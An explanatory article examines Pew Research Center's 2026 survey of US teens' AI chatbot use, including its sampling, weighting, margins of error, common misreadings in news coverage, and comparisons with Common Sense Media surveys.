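# Pew Research Center's 2026 report on US teens and AI chatbots

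## What the survey is and what it found

*How Teens Use and View AI*, by McClain, Anderson and colleagues, is a Pew Research Center report on how American teenagers use AI chatbots and what they expect of artificial intelligence. Pew published it on 24 February 2026. An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The figures come from an online survey of 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each, who answered between 25 September and 9 October 2025.

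Pew is a US polling and research organisation. It calls itself a nonpartisan "fact tank", takes no policy positions, and gets most of its money from its parent, The Pew Charitable Trusts. For this survey, the polling company Ipsos reached teens through their parents, who belonged to its standing panel of randomly recruited respondents. The results represent US teens who live with their parents, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.3 percentage points for the full sample.

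### The questions and the main results

Pew publishes a topline with each report, which lists the exact questions, who was asked each one, and the percentage who gave each answer. The teens' topline begins with general questions about AI. Pew asked how much teens had heard about it, whether its effect on society and on them personally over the next 20 years would be good or bad, and whether today's AI would do better or worse than people at six tasks, such as making a medical diagnosis or a hiring decision. It then asked whether they had heard of chatbots, whether they used them, how confident they felt using them, and whether they had ever used them for each of eight purposes. Pew asked teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork more about that use. It also asked teens who attend a school, but not those who are homeschooled, how often they thought students there used chatbots to cheat.

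The parents' part was shorter. Pew asked parents whether they had heard of chatbots, whether their teen used them as far as they knew, whether they ever talked with their teen about them, and which of the same eight purposes they would be okay with their teen using chatbots for. Pew relied on what teens and parents said and did not collect records of anyone's chatbot use.

Four outside specialists advised on the questionnaire, and two teenagers gave feedback on it. One specialist, Michael Madaio, works at Google Research, and Google makes Gemini, one of the chatbots Pew asked about by name. Pew notes that the advisers spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

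In the survey, 64% of teens said they use AI chatbots, and about three in ten said they do so every day. The most common uses were searching for information (57% of all teens), getting help with schoolwork (54%), and fun or entertainment (47%). Far fewer had ever used a chatbot for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). One teen in ten reported doing all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 59% of teens thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. When asked about the next 20 years, 36% of teens expected AI to be good for them personally and 15% expected it to be bad, while 31% expected it to be good for society and 26% expected it to be bad. Among all parents, 51% said their teen uses chatbots, and 18% would be okay with their teen getting emotional support or advice from one.

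### One survey, several publications

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) had already reported the 64% and the daily share on 9 December 2025, before the February report, along with the shares of teens who use each of six named chatbots. Most of the December report is about YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and other platforms, for which some of Pew's figures go back to 2014. Pew had never before asked teens about their overall chatbot use, so it has no earlier figure to compare with the 64%.

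The February report added what teens use chatbots for, the questions about schoolwork and cheating, teens' confidence with chatbots, their outlook on AI, and all of the parents' responses. McClain and colleagues repeat the 64% figure as their starting point and refer readers to the December report for it. Their topline includes the question behind the 64% but not the questions about how often teens use chatbots or which ones they use, so the original figures for those are in the December report.

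Pew used the same interviews for at least two more publications. *About 4 in 10 teens support cellphone bans in classrooms* (Park and Anderson, 2026), a short article published on 13 January 2026, reported that 41% of all teens would support keeping phones out of class and 17% would support a ban for the whole school day. *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026), a third full report published on 15 April, compared why teens use the three apps and how they think each affects their sleep, friendships and mental health. All the publications give the same number of teens and the same survey dates.

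The December and 2026 reports use the same set of survey answers, so their agreement on the 64% figure and the daily share adds no evidence for either number. This matters mostly for people who follow such figures through the news. Courthouse News Service's *Survey* (2026) listed both numbers among the findings of a Pew report "released Tuesday", and a reader who remembered them from December could easily suppose that a second survey had confirmed the first.

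### General assistants and companion apps

Pew asked teens whether they ever use "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". It gave these three examples, which are not all the same kind of product, instead of defining "chatbot".

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are general assistants. A teen can ask either one to explain a chemistry problem, shorten an article or draw a picture, and neither has to maintain a particular personality. Character.ai is a companion app, a chatbot designed mainly for personal conversation or role-play with a character. The Washington Times (2025) described AI companions as software that simulates human relationships and adopts "imaginary names and personalities".

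The line between companion chatbots and general assistants is blurry in practice, because whether a chatbot is a companion depends partly on how people use it. A teen who tells ChatGPT about a bad day at school is using a general assistant for company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, distinguishes companions by the role a chatbot plays. It has asked companies how they evaluate their chatbots "when acting as companions", and it observes that chatbots in general tend to communicate "like a friend or confidant".

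So the 64% does not measure how many teens use companion apps. Neither does the 12% who have turned to a chatbot for emotional support, because Pew did not ask which product they used. The survey's closest measure is the list of named chatbots in the December report, where Faverio and Sidoti found that 59% of all teens use ChatGPT and 9% use Character.ai.

### What a percentage is a percentage of

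Every percentage is a share of some group of people, called its base. Pew's topline often reports the same answer on two different bases, and the two percentages can be far apart, as they are for the question about emotional support.

Pew put that question only to the 894 teens who had already said that they use chatbots. Of those users, 18% said they had got emotional support or advice from one. Of all teens, the figure is 12%. Both numbers are correct and both describe the same teens. Users make up 64% of all teens, and 18% of 64% comes to about 12%. The rest of the full group divides into 52% who use chatbots but have not used them in this way, and 36% who never saw the question, because they do not use chatbots or had not heard of them. Pew counts this last group as not having done it, which is reasonable enough. (A reader with a calculator will notice that 894 is 61% of 1,458, not 64%.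 The 894 is a plain head count, while Pew's percentages count some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population.)

The survey has several filter questions in a row, each of which determines who gets the next question. Even the 64% figure depends on one, because Pew asked about use only if a teen had heard of chatbots. Of the 1,380 who had, 67% use them, which is 64% of all teens. The charts and text of Pew's reports nearly always give the share of all teens, while the topline usually starts with the share of the smaller group that was asked the question.

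Mixing up the two can change a result substantially. In a CNN story on the December report, Clare Duffy wrote that among teens who use chatbots daily, 16% do so several times a day or "almost constantly". Pew's 16% is a share of all teens. Duffy's wording would make these heavy users about one teen in twenty (16% of the roughly three in ten who use chatbots daily), but they are about one in six. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* correctly reports that more than half of the daily users are on chatbots several times a day or more.

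### Autumn 2025

Pew asked about schoolwork and personal use in particular because both were in the news that year. McClain and colleagues wrote that schools were moving quickly to write AI policies while students already used the tools for assignments, and that the use of chatbots for companionship had caught the attention of parents, advocates and lawmakers.

Not all schools had acted "quickly". *How School Districts Are Crafting AI Policy on the Fly* (Prothero and Vilcarino, 2025), which Pew's report links to at this point, cited a survey from that summer in which nearly half of teachers, principals and district leaders said their school or district had no AI policy. Another 16% said theirs set no meaningful limits on the use of AI in teaching. Only two states, Ohio and Tennessee, required districts to have comprehensive policies. Districts also took different approaches. Tucson, Arizona,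 allowed only high school students to use AI, while Arlington, Virginia, had decided against a formal policy and kept an online framework that several employees could change immediately.

Teachers were increasingly using AI too. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) cites survey figures from the research organisation RAND showing that 53% of English, math and science teachers used AI to plan lessons or to teach in spring 2025, up more than 25 percentage points from a survey the year before. Many of the teens who answered Pew's questions about schoolwork and cheating probably attended schools where staff used AI but there were no written rules on how students could use it.

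Worry about personal use was high when the interviews began. Two weeks earlier, on 11 September, the FTC had opened an inquiry into the potential harms to children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). The Washington Times reported that the commission voted unanimously to order seven companies to disclose how they profit from companions and what they had done to protect minors. The same week, the California State Assembly passed SB 243, a bill that would require chatbot operators to build in safeguards and give families a right to sue (Lennett, *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). By the time Pew released its first results in December, several AI companies, including OpenAI, faced legal action tied to teens' use of their chatbots, and Scientific American reported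 that US senators were suggesting a ban on AI companions for minors.

### How old the answers are

The publication dates make the survey look more recent than it is. McClain and colleagues' report appeared four and a half months after the last interview, and the social media report appeared six months after that interview. By December 2026 the answers were about fourteen months old. Every respondent who was 17 at the time of the survey had by then turned 18 and left the age group, and a new year of 13-year-olds had entered it.

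School rules have changed a little. According to Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year*, many districts had set some rules for AI before the 2026–27 school year but left decisions about classroom use to individual teachers and said little about use at home. Others still had no guidelines.

The share of people who use chatbots has probably changed more. Among US adults, it rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Pew figures cited in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). If use among teens has grown at a similar pace, 64% is too low for the end of 2026.

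A newer survey of young people suggests the same, but not conclusively. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported in October on data from Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, and by age 13 nearly three-quarters of children had used chatbots. In Pew's survey a year earlier, 57% of 13- and 14-year-olds said they use them. The difference may be partly due to growth and partly due to how the questions were worded, since a child who tried a chatbot once has used one, but might well answer no when Pew asks "Do you ever use" one.

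## How the teens and parents were chosen and how precise the results are

The parents who took part belonged to KnowledgePanel, Ipsos' online panel of about 60,000 people in some 52,000 households, according to *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel* (Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues, 2026). Ipsos recruits this probability panel by picking home addresses at random and inviting the people who live there, and nobody can join without an invitation.

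The addresses come from the US Postal Service's list of places where it delivers mail. McClain and colleagues cite an estimate that the list covers as much as 98% of the population, though some studies put the figure in the low 90s. Ipsos sends each chosen household a letter, a reply form and a dollar or two in cash. It then sends reminders and phones some of the households that have not replied. Homes without internet access get a tablet and a data plan, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics*. A panel made up only of connected homes would miss some of the teens least likely to use a chatbot. Ipsos also recruits in Spanish and writes to more addresses in groups that seldom join or soon leave, such as Hispanic households.

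Most people don't respond to the letter inviting them to join Ipsos' panel. In 2025, Ipsos sampled 635,000 households for recruitment and added 20,354 members, according to its *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026). About 3% of members dropped out each month.

### From 3,516 invitations to 1,458 pairs

Ipsos drew a random sample of 3,516 panel members who had said in an earlier questionnaire that they had a child aged 13 to 17, and emailed them on 25 September 2025. It sent reminders on 27 September and 1 October, and a third on 4 October to Hispanic parents who had not responded. Panel members received $10 for completing the survey, or $40 if they were non-Hispanic Black, a group whose response Pew wanted to encourage.

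Of the 3,516 parents, 2,331 responded. Ipsos checked again whether they had a teen of the right age, and 264 did not, which left 2,067 eligible parents. If a parent had more than one teen, Ipsos picked one at random so that parents could not choose the most willing child. The parent answered questions about that teen, and Ipsos asked for permission to contact the teen, who had a separate questionnaire. Pew counted a household only if both the parent and the teen finished.

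Both the parent and the teen completed the survey in 1,458 households. Pew excluded three more households for skipping at least a third of the questions. In the other 606 eligible households, 449 parents (almost three-quarters) did not consent to contact with their teen, 112 teens never started, and 45 teens stopped partway through. When a parent consented, about nine in ten teens finished the questionnaire.

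### A response rate of 1.2%

The higher of Pew's two response rates, 45%, covers only this survey. It is the 1,458 completed pairs divided by 3,252, the number of people Ipsos invited minus the 264 who turned out to have no teen in the age range.

But everyone Ipsos invited had already agreed to join the panel and had stayed in it. To cover the whole path from the first letter, Pew multiplies the share of people who joined the panel when invited (8%), the share of those who were still active when the survey began (33%), and the 45%:

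8% × 33% × 45% = 1.2%

Of every 1,000 people invited to join the panel, about 80 joined, 26 were still active in September 2025, and 12 took part in the survey with their teen.

That sounds disastrous, but a low response rate distorts a result only if the people who take part differ from those who don't on the matter in question. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, start from a formula for this distortion, which survey researchers call nonresponse bias:

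bias = Cov(Y, π) / average π

Here Y is whatever the survey measures, such as chatbot use, and π is each person's probability of taking part. Cov(Y, π), their covariance, measures how much the two rise and fall together. If teens who use chatbots are exactly as likely to take part as teens who don't, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, even at a response rate of 1.2%. But the formula divides by the average probability of taking part, so when that average is tiny, even a tiny difference between the groups can distort the result. Suppose 60% of all teens used chatbots, and 1.3% of users took part but only 1.1% of non-users. The unweighted estimate of chatbot use would then be 64%.

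Studies of actual surveys disagree on whether lower response rates go with more bias. The National Academies cite a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse and bias. Jabkowski and colleagues cite a later review of 69 papers, which found that surveys with lower response rates tend to have more bias. Wagner (2017), in *response rates and responsive design*, warned against concluding from the earlier work that response rates don't matter.

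Jabkowski and colleagues studied 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. They measured bias using respondents from two-person households of heterosexual couples, half of whom should be women. Response rates fell by seven or eight percentage points a decade, but bias did not grow. This is only partly reassuring, because the typical response rate in these surveys was around 50%, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the result holds when rates are very low.

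Evidence about KnowledgePanel itself is more useful here, although it comes from Ipsos. For *Who's Left Out?*, Barlas and Thomas (2021) sent a questionnaire under a different brand name to 3,300 households that had not responded to an invitation to join the panel, and 866 replied. The respondents were similar to panel members in age, race and income, but 23% used the internet for an hour or less in a typical week, compared with 12% of panel members. If families with teenagers show the same pattern, Pew's sample has too few of the least connected homes, and its figures for chatbot use are probably somewhat high. It is hard to say by how much, because Barlas and Thomas surveyed adults in early 2020 and three-quarters of the households they approached did not answer this time either.

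Coopersmith and colleagues instead compared the panel's answers in 2025 with federal surveys on subjects such as housing, health and volunteering. The average gap was between 2.1 and 2.4 percentage points, depending on how they drew and weighted the sample. This is a good result for a panel that so few people agree to join, but it comes from adults' answers on subjects less related to technology than chatbots.

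### How weighting works

Pollsters use weighting, which counts some respondents more than others, to correct for imbalances they can see. The parents were weighted first. Each parent's starting weight reflected their chance of being invited into the panel, so someone from a group that Ipsos contacts at twice the usual rate should count half as much.

The next step adjusted for how Pew chose whom to invite to this survey. Pew had deliberately oversampled Black and Hispanic parents, meaning it included more of them than their share of the population. This gave it enough interviews to report on Black and Hispanic families separately. Pew then lowered these families' weights so that they wouldn't have too much influence on the figures for all teens and all parents.

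The third step, called raking, adjusted the weights until the sample matched census figures for parents of teens on age and gender, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan or rural location, education, household income, household size and language proficiency. Raking adjusts for one trait at a time. Correcting the regions may move the incomes slightly away from the census figures, so the procedure repeats the whole list until all the traits match.

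Each teen's weight started from their parent's weight, which was then adjusted because only one teen was chosen per household. A teen with one sibling in the age range, for example, had half the chance of being chosen and so counts for about two teens. A final round of raking matched the sample to US teens who live with their parents, using the same traits except education.

Weighting changed the sample noticeably. Teens who lean Republican were 38% of those interviewed but make up 43% of the weighted sample, according to Faverio and Sidoti, even though Pew did not use party in the raking. The income mix probably changed more. Teens from households earning $75,000 or more were half of those interviewed, but Pew's results by income match its overall results only if these teens make up roughly two-thirds of the weighted sample. They are the income group most likely to use chatbots, which helps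 explain why Pew's 64% figure for chatbot use is higher than the unweighted share.

### Working out the margin of error

For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and counts equally, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the result as a proportion and n is the number of people interviewed. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, and pollsters usually quote that figure. With 1,458 teens it comes to 2.6 percentage points.

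Pew's margin of error is 3.3 points, rather than the 2.57 points of a simple random sample of the same size, because unequal weights make a sample less precise. When some teens count for several others, the result depends more heavily on a few people's answers. This loss of precision is called the design effect, and its size is the square of the ratio of the two margins, (3.3 / 2.57)², or about 1.65. Pew's 1,458 interviews are therefore as precise as a simple random sample of about 880 teens (1,458 / 1.65).

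The 3.3-point margin of error applies to results near 50%. For the 12% of all teens who have gotten emotional support or advice from a chatbot, the same formula with an effective sample size of 880 gives a margin of about 2.1 points, or roughly 10% to 14%. Results based only on the 894 teens who use chatbots are less precise. Their margin near 50% is about 4.2 points if the design effect is the same for this group.

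Smaller groups have wider margins of error. The table gives the margins Faverio and Sidoti report and the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

| Group of teens | Interviewed | Margin of error (points) | Equally precise simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,458 | ±3.3 | about 880 |
| Boys | 764 | ±4.5 | about 470 |
| Girls | 673 | ±4.8 | about 420 |
| White | 536 | ±4.9 | about 400 |
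| Hispanic | 492 | ±6.1 | about 260 |
| Black | 279 | ±7.8 | about 160 |
| Ages 13 to 14 | 612 | ±5.1 | about 370 |
| Ages 15 to 17 | 846 | ±4.2 | about 540 |
| Household income under $30,000 | 300 | ±7.9 | about 150 |
| Household income $30,000 to $74,999 | 431 | ±5.9 | about 280 |
| Household income $75,000 or more | 727 | ±4.2 | about 540 |

A result of 50% among Black teens could mean a true figure of about 42% to 58%, even with the oversampling. Checking whether two groups truly differ takes a separate test, because both figures have a margin of error.

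### What weighting cannot repair

The margin of error covers only chance in sampling. Families who did not take part may also differ from those who did in ways that age, income and the other census traits do not capture.

The most obvious concern is the 449 parents, more than a fifth of those eligible, who refused to let Pew contact their teen. Their reasons may well be connected with chatbots. Parents who closely guard their child's privacy might also restrict the child's apps, in which case Pew's figure for chatbot use is too high. Parents whose teen is going through a bad time might not want a pollster asking questions, in which case the figure for emotional support could be too low.

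If all 449 teens had taken part and everyone had counted equally, they would have been 24% of the sample. If 54% of them used chatbots, the overall figure would be about 62% instead of 64%, which is well within the margin of error. If only 44% did, it would be about 59%, which is outside it. And if they were twice as likely as the other teens to have turned to a chatbot for emotional support, the overall share who had done so would be 15% instead of 12%. Pew has some information that could narrow down the effect of their absence, because it asked eligible parents questions about their teen as well as for consent, but McClain and colleagues do not compare the parents who refused with those who agreed.

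Teens who do not live with a parent, including many in foster care or institutions, had no chance of selection. Their omission probably has little effect on the estimates of overall chatbot use. It could matter more for the estimates on emotional support if teens living away from their parents have fewer adults to turn to.

The overall figures include Asian teens, but Pew interviewed too few of them to report their results separately. It interviewed 1,307 White, Black and Hispanic teens and 151 others, many of them multiracial. Even if all 151 were Asian, the margin of error for Asian teens would be about 10 percentage points.

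Ipsos cites research showing that people are less inclined to give answers that make them look good when they fill in a form on a screen by themselves than when they talk to an interviewer. But these teens knew that a parent had agreed to the survey, and many probably answered at home with that parent nearby. Pew describes no step to keep parents from looking on. A teen who confides in a chatbot, or does most of his homework with one, has an obvious reason to say no if a parent might see the answer. This would make Pew's figures for those uses too low, and weighting can't correct untrue answers.

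### Would an opt-in poll have done better?

Many online polls use opt-in samples of people who sign themselves up, often through an advertisement that offers a reward. These samples are cheaper and can be much larger. With a response rate of 1.2%, random selection may no longer give Pew any advantage over them. Ipsos knows the chance that it will pick a given address, but nobody knows the chance that the people there will join and keep answering.

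Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 test in which Pew gave the same questionnaire to about 30,000 adults in three probability panels and three opt-in samples. Pew weighted all six in the same way and compared the answers with 28 figures from government surveys and records. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the age group closest to teenagers, the probability panels were off by 3.6 points and the opt-in samples by 11.2.

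All three probability panels, though, overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, while two of the opt-in samples came within one point. People who join panels are unusually engaged in politics, and weighting does not fully correct for this. The survey firm Verasight argues that people who decline probability surveys can differ from those who answer. It cites an analysis of 355 surveys of likely voters before the 2020 election, in which the surveys that used probability samples had an average error of 6%.

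The weaknesses of opt-in samples are more worrying for a survey of teens and chatbots. Ipsos cites a 2011 study in which people in opt-in panels were more likely than the general population to say they try new products before others do, so they could easily overstate use of a new technology. Opt-in samples also contain "bogus respondents", who click through a survey for the reward and mostly answer yes. In one opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*.

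People who fake survey responses can now use AI to do it, though researchers disagree about how many do. *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported on a study, paid for by the survey company Prolific, that found probable AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) cites another study that found signs of AI in 6% to 20% of cases in most of the panels it tested and in 41% in one. Pew Research Center (2026) considers panels recruited offline by random sampling "generally immune" to bogus respondents, since people cannot sign themselves up.

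Pew asked teens eight yes-or-no questions about what they use chatbots for. Any respondents who always answer yes would inflate the results, especially for uncommon uses. In the 2021 test, 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. If 8% of a teen sample said yes to everything and the true share who had turned to a chatbot for emotional support were 12%, the poll would show 19%. In the probability panels, only 1% to 2% answered this way, which could still add a percentage point or two to a figure as low as Pew's 12%.

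## How many teens use chatbots, how often and which ones

### The use question and its filter

Pew based its 64% figure for chatbot use on two questions. It first asked teens how much they had heard about AI chatbots "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". It then asked those who had heard a lot or a little, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot", followed by the same three examples.

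The other 5% of teens had heard nothing about chatbots. Pew did not ask them about use and counts them as non-users. Of the teens it did ask, 67% said yes, which is 64% of all teens (67% × 95%).

Another 31% of all teens had heard of chatbots but said they do not use them. These teens and the 5% make up the 36% whom Faverio and Sidoti report as non-users.

A few of the 5% may use a chatbot without knowing it, because a teen can ask Meta AI a question inside Instagram without seeing the word "chatbot". Even if all of them did, the total would only rise from 64% to 69%. Sampling error matters about as much, since it alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 61% to 67%.

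### How often teens use them

Pew then asked the 894 teens who use chatbots how often they do so.

| How often | All teens | Teens who use chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 4% | 6% |
| Several times a day | 12% | 19% |
| About once a day | 12% | 19% |
| Several times a week | 18% | 27% |
| Less often | 18% | 28% |
| Do not use chatbots | 36% | – |

The top three rows add up to 28% of all teens, which Pew rounds to "about three in ten" daily users. Among teens who use chatbots, 44% do so daily. Of all teens, 16% use chatbots several times a day or more, and 18% use them, but less often than several times a week.

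Pew's question about whether teens ever use chatbots set no minimum or time period, so a teen who only asks ChatGPT for help before exams twice a year can truthfully answer yes.

TikTok makes a good comparison, because Pew asked the same teens whether they "ever use" it. The result was 68%, barely more than for chatbots. But 61% of all teens use TikTok every day, more than twice the share who use chatbots daily. About nine in ten TikTok users are on it daily, and even among Facebook's much smaller group of teen users the figure is 62%. Chatbots have reached almost as many teens as TikTok has, but far fewer have made them a daily habit. (Frequency is not the same as importance, of course. A chatbot that writes a teen's essay once a week may matter more than a video app the teen opens every day.)

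Some news reports missed this distinction. 106.3 The Fox's *30% of teens are using AI chatbots daily* reports that 64% of teens use chatbots at least once a week. The weekly share is probably well below that, although Pew's answer options do not allow an exact figure. They jump from "several times a week" to "less often", so a teen who uses a chatbot only on Sundays is grouped with those who use one twice a year. EMARKETER's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week* adds up the four most frequent categories to get 46% of all teens, which is best read as a minimum.

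### Which chatbots they use

Pew showed teens who use chatbots a list of six products, in random order, and asked which ones they ever use.

| Chatbot | Company | All teens | Teens who use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 59% | 92% |
| Gemini | Google | 23% | 36% |
| Meta AI | Meta | 20% | 31% |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 14% | 23% |
| Character.ai | Character.AI | 9% | 14% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 3% | 5% |

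Nearly all teens who use chatbots use ChatGPT. Only 5% of all teens use chatbots but not ChatGPT, so most teens who use Gemini or Meta AI must use ChatGPT as well. The percentages in the last column add up to 201%, so teens who use chatbots use an average of two of the six.

ChatGPT's 59% is a share of all teens, but EMARKETER gives it as a share of "teen chatbot users". That would mean only 38% of all teens use ChatGPT (59% of the 64% who use chatbots).

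The order of the products below ChatGPT is less certain than it looks in the table. The three-point gap between Gemini and Meta AI could be due to chance. The survey's list of chatbots also had no "other" option and left out xAI's Grok, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the chatbot built into Snapchat, an app that 55% of teens use. A teen who uses only Snapchat's chatbot could be counted among the 64% of teens who use chatbots but not in any of the product figures.

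The 9% figure for Character.ai was soon out of date. Pew finished its interviews in October 2025. The next month, the company banned open-ended chat for minors after lawsuits alleging links to teen suicides, according to a presentation on AI companions by Michael Robb of Common Sense Media. Some teens may still use the app in other ways or have got around the ban.

### AI that teens may not count

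Much of the AI teens come across is not a chatbot in the usual sense. Google puts AI-written summaries above its search results, and Grammarly suggests better sentences as people type. A teen who gets answers from AI only through these summaries would be right to tell Pew they don't use chatbots.

Teens may also overlook real chatbots that are built into other apps and services. A teen who uses only Meta AI in Instagram might not think of it when the question mentions ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai, and after answering no would not see the list that includes Meta AI. The same could happen with Gemini, which Google has built into several of its products. The reported shares for Meta AI and Gemini may therefore be too low, though some teens could also have ticked Gemini because they had seen AI summaries in Google's search results.

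Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), released in June, suggests roughly how much a broader question raises the reported rate of use. The research firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026, more than five months after Pew's interviews. SSRS, like Ipsos, reached the children through parents on a probability panel. The margin of error is 3.8 percentage points, and the response rate was 4%, calculated the same way as Pew's 1.2%.

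SSRS did not filter out children who had never heard of AI. It showed everyone a definition, which described AI as a kind of computer program that "learns from a lot of information" and listed five types with examples. It then asked how often, if ever, they "use or interact with any type of AI", and 86% did so at least occasionally. The shares of all children who had ever used each type were:

- AI summaries in search results: 75%
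- chatbots: 67%
- image or video generators: 41%
- learning tools, such as the AI tutor Khanmigo: 38%
- writing assistants, such as Grammarly: 34%

(A label under the chart of these figures gives the base as children who use AI, but that must be a mistake. Common Sense Media counts 823 children as chatbot users, which is 68% of the 1,204 interviewed and 80% of the 1,032 who use AI.)

At least 19% of the children had used AI of some kind but never a chatbot (86% minus 67%). Pew asked only about chatbots, so its survey would count them as non-users.

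Google also appears more popular when its AI search summaries are included. When asked which AI they use most, 40% of all children named ChatGPT and 24% named a Google product, including the search summaries. ChatGPT's lead is smaller than in Pew's results, where its share is more than two and a half times Gemini's.

Even the broad definition probably missed some AI use. Only 29% of teens in the Common Sense Media survey said they use or interact with AI every day. Pew found that 97% of teens go online daily, and anyone who searches Google regularly will often see AI summaries, so the share who come across AI on an ordinary day is probably much higher. Many teens apparently do not count AI answers they did not ask for.

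### A second survey, about free time

On 27 October, Common Sense Media (2026) published another national survey, *Tech and Media Use by Tweens and Teens*, with 1,211 respondents aged 9 to 17. It is easily confused with the June survey because the organisation calls both a "census", although each sampled about 1,200 children. The October survey covers what children do in their free time, from television and games to social media, and is the first in its series to include generative AI tools "such as chatbots and companions".

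The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research and testing arm, reports the results in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Of all the children, 65% had used AI in their free time. Among teens, 77% had, and 47% used it at least weekly. Children who used AI the day before the survey spent about an hour on it. Only 11% of teens who use AI said they enjoy it "a lot". Supreet Mann, who wrote the article, suggests that teens may think of AI as a tool, like a search engine or a word processor, rather than as entertainment. That would fit Pew's finding that many teens who use chatbots do so only now and then.

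The 65% is close to Pew's 64% only by coincidence. Nearly half the age range in the October survey is under 13, and these younger children bring the average down. Pew's 64% should be compared with the 77% for teens. The headline on Chatterjee's story, "Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots", omits the survey's qualifiers "ever" and "free time", so a reader could easily take it for Pew's result.

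### Why the totals differ

The table compares the three surveys. Common Sense Media does not give a June figure for chatbot use among all teens, so the table's figure is calculated from its results for ages 13 to 15 (71%) and 16 to 17 (77%), weighting each year of age equally.

| | Pew | Common Sense Media, June | Common Sense Media, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Interviews September–October 2025 | Interviews March 2026 | Published October 2026 |
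| Ages | 13 to 17 | 9 to 17 | 9 to 17 |
| What counts as use | "Ever use" a chatbot | Use or interact with any AI; have ever used a chatbot | Have ever used AI, such as chatbots and companions, in free time |
| All respondents | 64% | 86% any AI, 67% chatbots | 65% |
| Teens aged 13 to 17 | 64% | About 73% chatbots | 77% |
| Regular use among teens | 28% daily, at least 46% weekly | 29% daily (any AI) | 47% weekly (free time) |

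Among teens alone, Pew's figure is the lowest, about nine points below the June survey's and 13 below the October survey's. Chance alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

Wording explains at least part of these differences. Common Sense Media's figures include teens who tried a chatbot once, while Pew's "Do you ever use" question probably leaves most of them out. The June survey also gave six examples of chatbots, including Gemini and Grok, while Pew gave three, and more examples remind more teens of something they have used.

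Growth between the surveys probably explains some of the rest, since chatbot use among adults was also rising. But daily use was 28% in Pew's survey and 29% in the June survey, even though the June figure came later and covers every kind of AI, so these figures are only weak evidence of growth. If many more teens had started using chatbots over the winter, daily use would probably have risen too, unless most of the new users were only trying them out.

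The October survey is harder to interpret. Its 47% for weekly use is almost the same as Pew's 46%, but it covers only free time. A teen who uses ChatGPT every week only for homework would count in Pew's figure and should not count in this one, which suggests that weekly use for all purposes had risen by 2026. But Pew's 46% leaves out teens who use a chatbot exactly once a week. These differences affect the comparison in opposite ways, and neither survey gives enough detail to tell which is larger.

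Asking only about free time seems to have made little difference to the overall totals. One would expect this limit to lower the figure, but 77% of teens had used AI in their free time, compared with about 73% who had used a chatbot at all in the June survey, which had no such limit. The gap is small enough to be chance. Most children who use AI use it for fun (89% in the June survey), so the limit would exclude few users. Some may also have ignored it and counted homework.

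An earlier Common Sense Media survey is a more extreme example of how wording can affect results. According to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, 72% of teens aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions at least once. Companions are only one kind of chatbot, yet this share is higher than Pew's for chatbots of every kind. Part of the gap again comes from the difference between having tried something and using it. Jacqueline Nesi, a researcher who studies teens and technology, suggested that the figures could be slightly inflated if teens had any chatbot in mind when they answered. The survey tried to prevent this with a definition, which Robb reproduces, that excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. Teens may have skimmed the definition or counted personal chats with ChatGPT.

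### Newer figures and usage records

Pew does not seem to have published a newer figure for teens' chatbot use as of early December 2026. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) compared adults of different ages, so it cannot update the 64%. Pew surveyed teens every autumn from 2023 to 2025 and released the last two rounds in December. If it kept to this schedule in 2026, it could soon publish the first real measure of change. Common Sense Media also plans to repeat its June survey in the coming years with new groups of children.

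All of these figures are self-reported, and teens may find it hard to say how often they use something they open for a minute at a time. Records from their devices could provide a check. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Report* describes a Common Sense Media study that used data from the phones of 11- to 17-year-olds to track their overall smartphone use. A similar study of chatbots could compare how often teens open the ChatGPT app with how often they say they use it.

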